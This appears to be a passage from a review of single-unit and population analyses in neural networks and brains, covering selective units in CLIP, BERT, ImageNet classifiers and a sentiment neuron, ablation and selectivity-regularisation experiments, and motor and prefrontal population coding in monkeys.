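Gale and colleagues admit that how good a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a question of definition. They suggest that one reasonable standard is that, at some threshold, the unit fires for most pictures of its class and for fewer pictures of anything else. They think these units fall well short of being detectors, and that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

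Bowers and colleagues had earlier found perfectly selective units for single letters and words in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. These units appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one by one. Bowers proposes that patterns spread over many units blend into an ambiguous mixture when several are active together, while separate units for separate words stay readable. An image classifier avoids this problem because it handles one picture at a time. However, the recurrent networks were also much smaller, and Gale and colleagues accept that size could explain the difference.

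### The Spider-Man neuron

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units that look much more like human concept cells. The OpenAI researchers found them in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Another unit, for the television series *Friends*, responds to Jennifer Aniston.

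They sampled 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision side and judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic and 6 per cent uninterpretable. With so small a sample, the true share of interpretable units could be from 64 to 88 per cent. They also relied on the images that activated each unit most and on optimised images, and AlexNet's butterfly unit would have looked convincing from its top images.

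Goh and colleagues examined one unit, for "Donald Trump", more thoroughly. They collected about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90 per cent of the pictures that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. This is much better evidence than a page of top examples, because the pictures cover the unit's whole range. But the 90 per cent figure includes only pictures above the cut-off. We can't tell from it how many pictures of Trump fell below, and missed pictures were half of the problem with the butterfly unit.

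The unit also responded, more weakly, to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump. The Aniston cell in a human patient responded to Lisa Kudrow in a similar way. Goh and colleagues therefore decided against calling these units grandmother neurons. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a single dedicated one. The same can be true of places. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit.

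### An illusion in BERT

The Trump unit's label held up on varied pictures, but other labels hold only on the dataset the researcher used to find them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that represents a sentence with 768 numbers in its final layer. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

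The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on a particular date, such as an air battle in September 1940, and those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

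To find out how common this was, the researchers used four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in all. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. So the patterns were real, but they changed with the dataset, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

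Random directions, which are fixed combinations of units with randomly chosen weights, did just as well. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for these directions. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore no evidence that the unit is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together in its representation space, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Datasets occupy different regions of that space, so each has a different group of sentences furthest in a given direction.

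Some meanings did hold up across datasets. The researchers also checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9 per cent in all four. The 1.9 per cent is far more than chance would produce, but a researcher with one dataset could not have told these pairs from the others.

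### Testing the tests

If labels can be this misleading, the scores used to rate them need checking too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all such scores compare a unit's activation on each input with whether the proposed concept is present in that input.

Their example is a unit that fires for pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires for the first three.

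| Proposed label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers get the first score when they show people only the top-activating pictures. That score cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". The overlap score, which network dissection also uses, identifies the right label.

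Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, so that half of the dog pictures, for instance, no longer counted as dogs. In the extra-labels test, they added about as many false labels as there were true ones. A useful score should drop in both tests. They tested 18 scores on units from vision and language models, as well as on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Only five of the scores met the standard for passing, which was to drop for more than 90 per cent of units in every test.

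Adding false labels did not lower the score based on top-activating inputs for any unit. The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept, which is the numerator of the selectivity index, also failed. In the missing-labels test on real units, it dropped only about 60 per cent of the time. This makes sense if the concept is dogs, for example, and dogs are rare. The pictures that keep their dog labels activate the unit as strongly as before, and the relabelled ones are too few among the other pictures to change that group's average much, so both averages hardly move.

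Correlation, the score used for text explanations, passed when the researchers sampled inputs at random. Because a unit may be inactive on nearly every input, a common shortcut is to take half the sample from the inputs that activate it most. With that shortcut, the correlation score dropped for only 60 per cent of real units in the extra-labels test. In a separate comparison on units with known functions, the shortcut lowered correlation's performance from 0.88 to 0.66, where 1 means that every correct explanation outranks every wrong one.

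Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The overlap score passes them, but network dissection still labelled units as bus detectors when they detected buses poorly, partly because its threshold of 0.04 is so low.

### Searches in 2026

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for units that stand for a single concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner had the model predict four things from hospital emergency department records, including death in hospital and transfer to intensive care, and they used diagnostic codes as the concepts. They scored each of the model's 2,304 units on how strongly its activation was associated with each diagnosis, compared with the other units. A unit's selectivity was the share of its total score that came from a single diagnosis.

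The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations. The best unit was statistically significant for two of the four predictions, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. A selectivity of 0.73 is hard to interpret because the value depends on how many diagnoses are in the set. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) repeated the search in a newer version of TabPFN and found higher selectivity with 24 broad diagnoses than with hundreds of narrow ones, simply because fewer diagnoses shared the total. Under 1 per cent of units were both significantly associated with a diagnosis and selective for it.

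Language models have produced more promising candidates. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) gave seven models phrases about 200 well-known people, places and other entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". For each entity, they looked for the MLP neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name, compared with its activity on 399 general prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron ranked first for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", and another ranked first for Paris in several languages. These neurons resemble a concept cell, which responds to both a face and a written name, more closely than anything in AlexNet does. The results were weaker in most of the other models.

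This method selects neurons that respond consistently to an entity, but a neuron can respond consistently to Obama without responding only to Obama. On the published list, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Most entities have a top neuron of their own, but the list doesn't show what else each neuron responds to.

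Useful labels for neurons may be common even if neurons that stand for only one concept are rare. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of MLP neurons that handle one step of a task, such as identifying the state a city is in. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which short descriptions predicted when neurons would be strongly active.

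### What is left of the sampling problem

A hundred pictures are too few to show whether a brain cell responds to one thing or to fifty. With a network, an experimenter can show pictures of 10,000 things and find every one that activates a unit, instead of estimating the unit's selectivity from a handful of responses. If a unit is claimed to respond to only one thing, a single strong response to a picture of something else refutes the claim. Gale and colleagues found such responses in every AlexNet unit they tested.

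However, even a large collection is only a sample of what the network could receive, and it may be unrepresentative. Bolukbasi and colleagues had more than 160,000 Quora questions, and another million would probably have seemed to confirm that neuron 221 stood for songs. A different kind of text exposed the mistake. The number of inputs therefore matters much less than it does in hospital recordings, and their variety matters more. Researchers who think they have found a unit for Obama should test it on other presidents, other people named Barack and text that seems unrelated to him.

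Complete access also makes chance matches a problem on a scale that few brain researchers have faced. Knauer and colleagues tested the 4,608 units of the newer TabPFN against 660 diagnoses, or about three million pairs. At the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 150,000 apparent matches. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the diagnoses among the patients and compared each real result with the strongest result anywhere in the shuffled data. A researcher who scrolls through thousands of units until one looks like a grandmother cell is making a similar search without this correction.

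## Does a unit's selectivity show that the network relies on it?

Even a perfectly accurate label doesn't show that the network uses the unit. A unit could activate for every bed and nothing else, yet have no effect on later layers. Neuroscientists faced this problem with cells that seemed to make a decision.

### Two brain areas that follow a decision

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving. The monkeys watched it for about a second, then reported their choice by looking at one of two targets. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT) fire most for motion in a particular direction. Cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) behave more like a running total of the evidence. Their firing rises or falls while the monkey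 watches, and changes faster when the motion is stronger. LIP therefore looked like a good candidate for where the brain makes the decision.

The researchers measured how closely a cell's firing followed the monkey's choices using a number called choice probability. For two trials with identical motion but different choices, it is the chance that someone could tell from the cell's firing alone which choice went with which trial. Guessing gives 0.5. The MT cells averaged 0.54 and the LIP cells 0.70, so LIP followed the choice much more closely.

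The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that the cells had stopped firing. With MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5 per cent. It recovered when the pattern moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells did not cover, so drowsiness did not explain the drop. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by only 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The drug did have some effect in LIP. In another task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9 per cent less often.

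The decision depended heavily on the area whose cells followed the choice only weakly, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on it. LIP may be receiving signals about a decision made elsewhere. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* warns that a cell's choice probability can come from top-down signals sent back by higher areas, in which case it is no evidence of the cell's own influence.

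The result for LIP is less settled than the result for MT. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much of the area as Katz and colleagues had, in four monkeys. In the first hundred trials, all four chose the target on the opposite side less often. This bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the cells stayed silent, and in three of the monkeys it was also weaker on later days. Other neurons had presumably taken over. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a lesion with no effect does not rule out a causal role. Katz and colleagues had looked for such compensation and found no sign of it, but they may have silenced too few of the relevant cells. Even in the larger experiment, the main effect was a bias towards one side, and any loss of sensitivity differed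 from monkey to monkey. LIP probably does contribute to these choices, but a choice probability of 0.70 could not have shown how much.

In other cases selectivity is a good guide. When Sadagopan and colleagues silenced face-selective cells, they mainly impaired face detection. The parietal cortex also has cells that respond to particular numbers of items, but their selectivity is again a poor guide. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* suggests that these cells may belong to a general system for whatever categories matter in the current task, including number, colour and reward size. Researchers could not have distinguished these cases from recordings alone.

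### Damage to one class and damage overall

Experimenters can silence the units of an artificial network one at a time, with no drug spreading into neighbouring tissue. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues did this in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer network for photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for the thousand categories of ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated the selectivity index, set the activation to zero and measured how much the network's error on new pictures rose. If a network relied most on its selective units, removing the most selective ones should have raised the error most.

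The rank correlation between the two orderings is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the digit network it was 0.095, which is almost no correlation. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

Part of that negative value could be an effect of depth. Selectivity rises from early to late layers, while ablation does more damage in early layers. Pooling all the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and the later layers had none, so high selectivity was not a useful sign of importance in any layer.

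They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful and that studying a network through them could be misleading. They also found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units less selective and networks more robust to ablation. But they acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes. A unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, bicycles and lorries, so it would get a low selectivity score however well it detected wheels.

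Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed single units and measured how much accuracy fell for each class. One of their networks, an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, had a unit whose most activating pictures showed beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

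Both figures can be true because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on 365 classes. Removing a unit could take one class from perfect accuracy to zero and still lower the overall figure by only 100/365, or 0.27 points. The test set had 200 pictures of each kind of scene, or 73,000 in all, so a fall of 0.2 points means about 146 more mistakes. Youth hostels account for 46 of them and bedrooms for 30, so about half of the net increase in mistakes came from two classes.

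Removing a unit that matters to only a few classes therefore can't lower overall accuracy much. Removing a less selective unit can lower it more, by slightly reducing accuracy on many classes. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this in their scene network, where the more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt accuracy on the worst-affected class. The findings of Morcos and colleagues are still valid, but they don't show that a network can do without its selective units.

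Looking only at the worst-affected class can overstate a unit's importance, because that class's drop in accuracy is the largest of 365 and some of it will be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by ablating random directions, which lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing real units did. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

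Selectivity still did not reliably predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class. The classifier was right 38 per cent of the time on networks it had not seen in training, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes. Most classes also depended on several units. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

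### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation also cannot show whether the network needed to develop a selective unit in the first place, because the network learned its task with that unit present. If several units do the same job, removing one may have little effect even though the job is essential.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by changing selectivity during training. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For an image classifier, the loss is normally a measure of classification error. They added a second term:

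loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

To get the mean selectivity, the researchers averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer, then over the layers. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class. When α is zero, training is normal. When α is −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training pushes selectivity down unless doing so would raise the classification loss by more. When α is positive, training pushes selectivity up.

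Leavitt and Morcos first applied this to ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on a smaller version of ImageNet. Normal training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, about a third of its normal level, and accuracy was no different from normal. The network started to do worse only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, did not improve, but they could cut its selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2 per cent in accuracy.

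Increasing selectivity harmed both networks. Even the smallest increase tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25 per cent.

However, a network could satisfy the added term by moving its selectivity somewhere the index doesn't measure. Suppose unit A's activation averages 3 for dogs and 2 for cats, and unit B's averages 2 for both. With only these two classes, A's selectivity index is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2, and B's is 0. But if a later layer subtracts B from A, the result averages 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, so the network would still have a perfectly selective dog detector, spread over two units with low selectivity indices.

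Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any reversible linear remixing of the units. If the added term had only caused remixing, a low-selectivity network should have been about as similar to a normal network as to another low-selectivity one. It was less similar to the normal network at every strength of the term except the weakest in ResNet18. They then searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as they strengthened the term, so the networks had lost some selectivity rather than just moving it from single units into combinations of units.

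In the last two convolutional layers of both networks, though, the maximum hardly changed. Class-selective combinations remained there, close to the output, where a network has to separate its classes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these networks don't need highly selective single units, but much weaker evidence that they don't need selective directions.

It also shows what a network could have learned, while ablation shows what a particular network uses. A scene classifier trained in this way might learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied had one and lost 15 points on bedrooms when it was removed. Someone who wants to understand a finished network needs to know what that network uses.

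It is odd that networks keep developing class-selective units if they don't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, followed a 50-layer network through training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs everywhere except in the last block of layers. The network learned less well when the researchers strongly suppressed selectivity in the early and middle blocks from the start, but did about as well as a normal network when they waited one epoch before doing so.

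They suggest that selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are mostly left over from this first stage. In those blocks, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random, but in the last block it did more. These tests measured overall accuracy, so they could have missed damage to single classes, as the 2018 tests did. Even so, they suggest that a unit may be selective because of a function it served earlier in training, which a researcher who records only from the finished network would miss.

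### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known selective unit in a language model by accident. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's activations at the end of each review. They added a penalty that favored using few units, and the classifier relied heavily on one.

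This unit's activation rose and fell with the tone of the text. In an example from OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a sentence describes something that "got lost in the film", and the activation dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence. A threshold on this one unit classified full-length film reviews correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

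Adding the other units to the classifier would improve it very little even if they contained the same information as the sentiment unit, so the small improvement doesn't show that they lack it. To find out, someone had to remove the sentiment unit and test how well the others did.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the original model. They trained new classifiers with and without the unit and measured their accuracy:

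| Units available to the classifier | Short film-review extracts | Full-length film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the short extracts, classifiers using 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment unit on its own. So sentiment information was spread widely through the network, and the sentiment unit was just an unusually convenient place to read it.

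But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, leaving it in place while the language model processed each review. Units in a recurrent network influence one another at every step, so some of the other units may have held information about sentiment that they received from the sentiment unit. The experiment shows that a classifier can decode sentiment without reading this unit, but it doesn't test whether the language model needs the unit to predict text.

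Radford and colleagues had come closer to that question in 2017. They fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews, and the reviews came out correspondingly positive ("Best hammock ever!") or negative. This is direct evidence that the unit affects what the model writes. But they printed only a handful of random samples without scoring them, and one of the samples meant to be negative opens with "great product". Forcing a unit to an extreme value also doesn't show how much the model depends on it in ordinary use. To measure that, an experimenter would have to silence the unit inside the model and see how much worse the model became at predicting emotional text in particular.

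Even the label "sentiment" needs some qualification. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every short extract, the accuracy of the classifier that used all 4,096 units fell from 92 to 52 per cent. The activations at the end of a review mostly reflect the last few words, which fits the original description of the unit as tracking local sentiment.

Sentiment is also easy to read from later language models, though usually from a direction across many units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of models, and that changing the activations along it changes the models' behaviour.

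### Was single-unit research untested intuition?

In a second, broader critique, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers too often find a unit with an appealing meaning and assume that it matters to the network. They say researchers should "question their 'wow'", because a striking picture makes people feel they have understood something, whether or not the picture is representative.

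They give a series of increasingly strong hypotheses. A weak one predicts only that selective neurons exist. A better one predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. A strong one predicts which kind of accuracy will fall. For example, removing neurons that respond to curves should hurt performance on pictures of round objects, and the more selective the neuron, the bigger the drop should be. A strong hypothesis is also paired with a rival, for instance that removing a curve direction spread across many neurons will do more damage than removing single neurons.

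The criticism is fair to much of the work that labels units from their most activating inputs. For example, one BERT neuron seemed to stand for songs until Bolukbasi and colleagues tried other text. The criticism is less fair to single-unit research as a whole. Zhou and colleagues had already run something close to the strong test two years earlier, checking which classes lost accuracy and comparing units with random directions. The 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues ran only the middle version of the test, because it measured the damage to the network's overall performance. Radford and colleagues had also intervened on their unit, though rather informally.

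Leavitt and Morcos also cite the sentiment neuron as evidence against single-unit explanations. They write that removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment, but the removal affected only a separate classifier. They do praise one study of single units, in which Bau and colleagues (2019) found sets of units in image generators that control whether windows or people appear.

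Other experiments suggest that selectivity for features may be a better guide to whether a network relies on a unit than selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to the angle of an edge hurt image classifiers more than removing less tuned units. They also cite Dalvi and colleagues (2019), who found the same for units selective for linguistic features in language networks. When Amjad and colleagues (2018) removed several units at once, selectivity appeared somewhat beneficial, although removing single units had suggested otherwise. We would expect this difference if some selective units have duplicates.

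In larger language models, researchers now more often combine the search for selective units with an intervention. In 2025 Tak and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both looked for units that respond to emotion and examined whether those units have a causal role. Comparing affected with unaffected cases matters as much here as it did for bedrooms. To test whether Qwen2.5-7B relies on its Obama neuron, for example, an experimenter would silence the neuron and compare the model's answers about Obama with its answers about other presidents. The model's average score on thousands of unrelated questions would hardly change, even if it could no longer identify Obama.

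## How do populations of brain cells carry information that single cells do not?

Removing one selective unit from a network often does little damage because other units carry the same information. A group of cells can also carry information that no single cell in it carries. The classic example comes from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls voluntary movement.

### The population vector

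A monkey can aim its hand precisely at a button, but the motor cortex cells that help to control its arm each respond to a wide range of directions. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to push a central button and then whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. They recorded from 282 cells that were active during arm movements. A simple rule described 224 of them:

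firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's baseline rate, and k is how strongly direction affects the rate. For one cell, b was 17.4 spikes per second and k was 17.3. The rule predicts about 35 spikes per second for a movement in the preferred direction, 17 for one at right angles to it, and almost none for one in the opposite direction. If the movement is 30 degrees off the preferred direction, the predicted rate drops only to about 32. The average movement lasted 0.435 seconds, so the cell would fire about one fewer spike. The predicted rate is also the same for every movement 30 degrees off, whichever side it is on.

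Several cells together can resolve this. For example, four cells might prefer movements at 0° (right), 90° (up), 180° (left) and 270° (down), while the hand moves at 30°. If b is subtracted and k is 1, each cell's response is the cosine of the angle between 30° and its preferred direction. Each cell then contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the size of its response. A negative response means that the cell fires below its baseline, and it reverses the arrow.

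| Preferred direction | Response relative to baseline | Rightward part of arrow | Upward part of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 180° | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 270° | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 1.73 | 1 |

The summed arrow goes 1.73 to the right and 1 up, so it points at 30°, the direction of the movement. Georgopoulos and colleagues called this sum the population vector. Without noise, the first two cells would be enough, but real firing rates vary from trial to trial, and adding more cells averages out much of the variation.

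With all 224 cells, the true direction generally fell within the 95 per cent confidence region around the population vector. The researchers saw no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions, so nothing in their sample looked like a localist code for direction. In earlier experiments with movements on a flat surface, they calculated the vector every 20 milliseconds and found that it predicted the movement before it began. *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) reported the same for three-dimensional movements, using 475 cells.

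Being able to calculate the direction of a movement from activity in the motor cortex doesn't show that the motor cortex specifies directions. In *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements*, Todorov built a model in which the cells control muscle activation instead. The model includes the effects of a muscle's length and speed on its force, and of the arm's shape and inertia on the hand's motion. As Scott (2000) explains in *Population vectors and motor cortex*, the model's population vectors still tend to point in the direction of movement, so we would expect an accurate population vector on either theory. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* favours a third account over the idea that cells are tuned to properties of the movement. In this account, the activity at each moment drives the activity at the next.

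### Cells that respond to combinations

The cells that contribute to the population vector all respond to the same variable. In the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules, many cells instead respond to a combination of what the animal sees, which rule applies and what it is about to do. This mixed selectivity allows a cell that receives their signals to do things it otherwise couldn't, although it also makes the mixed cells hard to label and can look like disorder.

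The simplest case is the exclusive-or problem. Two variables, *a* and *b*, can each be −1 or +1, and an output cell should fire only when they differ.

| *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | Should the output cell fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | No |

Suppose that one input cell follows *a* and another follows *b*. A linear readout, which is a rough model of a neuron, fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero:

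w₁a + w₂b + c > 0

It fires in both "yes" rows only if w₁ − w₂ + c and −w₁ + w₂ + c are positive. These add up to 2c, so c must be positive. It stays silent in both "no" rows only if w₁ + w₂ + c and −w₁ − w₂ + c are zero or less. These also add up to 2c, so c must be zero or less, which means no choice of weights works for all four rows.

If a third input cell follows the product *a* × *b*, the output cell can solve the problem by firing when the product is negative. The third cell has to combine the variables nonlinearly. A cell that followed *a* + *b* would not help, because the output cell can already add its inputs.

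Miller and Fusi (2013) describe a version closer to a real experiment, in which an animal learns that picture A goes with A′ and picture B with B′. If each input cell encodes only the first picture or only the second, no linear readout can respond to both correct pairs without also responding to a wrong one. Adding one cell that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after the animal has seen A makes such a readout possible.

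Two binary variables define four situations, and there are 16 ways of choosing which of them should make the output cell fire. A linear readout of single-variable cells can produce 14 of the 16, but with four variables it can produce only 1,882 of 65,536. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that mixed selectivity matters because a brain area full of specialised cells would severely limit what a simple readout could do.

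### Mixed selectivity in monkeys

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this advantage in recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, it either judged whether a new sequence matched the first (recognition) or saw three objects and had to look at the original two in the right order (recall). Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

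They first tested whether the population carried information missing from the cells' average responses. They added noise to each neuron's data until its average firing was the same in both tasks, but kept the differences between individual conditions. No neuron was then selective for the task by the usual definition. Early in the trial, a decoder could not distinguish the two tasks, but its accuracy rose well above chance as the monkey saw more objects, because the task still affected how each neuron responded to particular objects.

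They then estimated the dimensionality of the activity, which is the smallest number of axes needed to locate the activity patterns for the different conditions. If the patterns all lie on a line, the dimensionality is one. Noise makes dimensionality hard to measure directly, so they counted the ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups that a linear readout could learn, and took the base-2 logarithm of that count. There are 2²⁴ possible divisions, or about 17 million, so the maximum dimensionality is 24.

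The estimated number of dimensions for the recorded neurons approached that maximum as the population grew. Simulated neurons that each followed only one variable stayed below eight dimensions, which corresponds to fewer than 256 divisions. To study populations of more than 237 neurons, however, the researchers created extra ones by swapping the object labels on real neurons' responses. They had also recorded the neurons at different times and combined the recordings afterwards.

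Twenty-four kinds of grandmother cell, each responding to only one condition, would also have produced the maximum dimensionality. The researchers ruled out this explanation because most of the neurons responded to many conditions.

In the recall task, which had 12 conditions, the dimensionality of the monkeys' neural activity was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder could identify both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten what they saw. When the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the neurons' mixed selectivity from the data, this difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials almost disappeared.

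This fits the idea that the monkeys needed the mixed responses to choose correctly, but it is a correlation. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, point out that a readout can also fail because neural activity is noisier, as it is when animals explore instead of following a rule. Rigotti and colleagues had found that changes in the variability of single neurons did not explain their result, which answers part of this objection. But they did not reduce the dimensionality to see whether the monkeys made more mistakes.

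Mixed cells also work alongside simpler ones. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same or different, a task much like the exclusive-or problem. Their prefrontal cortex contained mixed cells as well as cells that responded only to number, only to order or only to the decision. The decision took up few dimensions, and a decoder for it also worked on new pairs of numbers. High dimensionality may help the brain work out an answer, while a code with fewer dimensions makes the answer easier to apply to new cases.

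### The population doctrine

Barlow argued in his neuron doctrine that researchers should look at single cells and their interactions. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (Saxena and Cunningham, 2019) describes a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation instead. Ebitz and Hayden set out five ideas behind this view. The first is the state space, which has one axis for each cell, so the whole population's activity at any moment is a single point. If three cells fire at 10, 25 and 5 spikes per second, the point is (10, 25, 5). The manifold is the part of the space that the activity occupies. A coding dimension is a direction along which activity changes with some variable, such as the colour of an object, and a subspace is a smaller space made up of several directions. Dynamics are the influences that determine where the point moves next.

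Ebitz and Hayden argue that population research is more than a new name for recording from more cells, and that large recordings are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They cite several findings that someone looking at one cell at a time would probably have missed. In the monkey temporal lobe, for example, the direction of the population's activity in state space indicates which object is in view. Jaegle and colleagues found that the magnitude of that activity, roughly the total across all the cells, predicts how well the object will be remembered. A researcher interested in cells tuned to that object would have had no reason to include the others.

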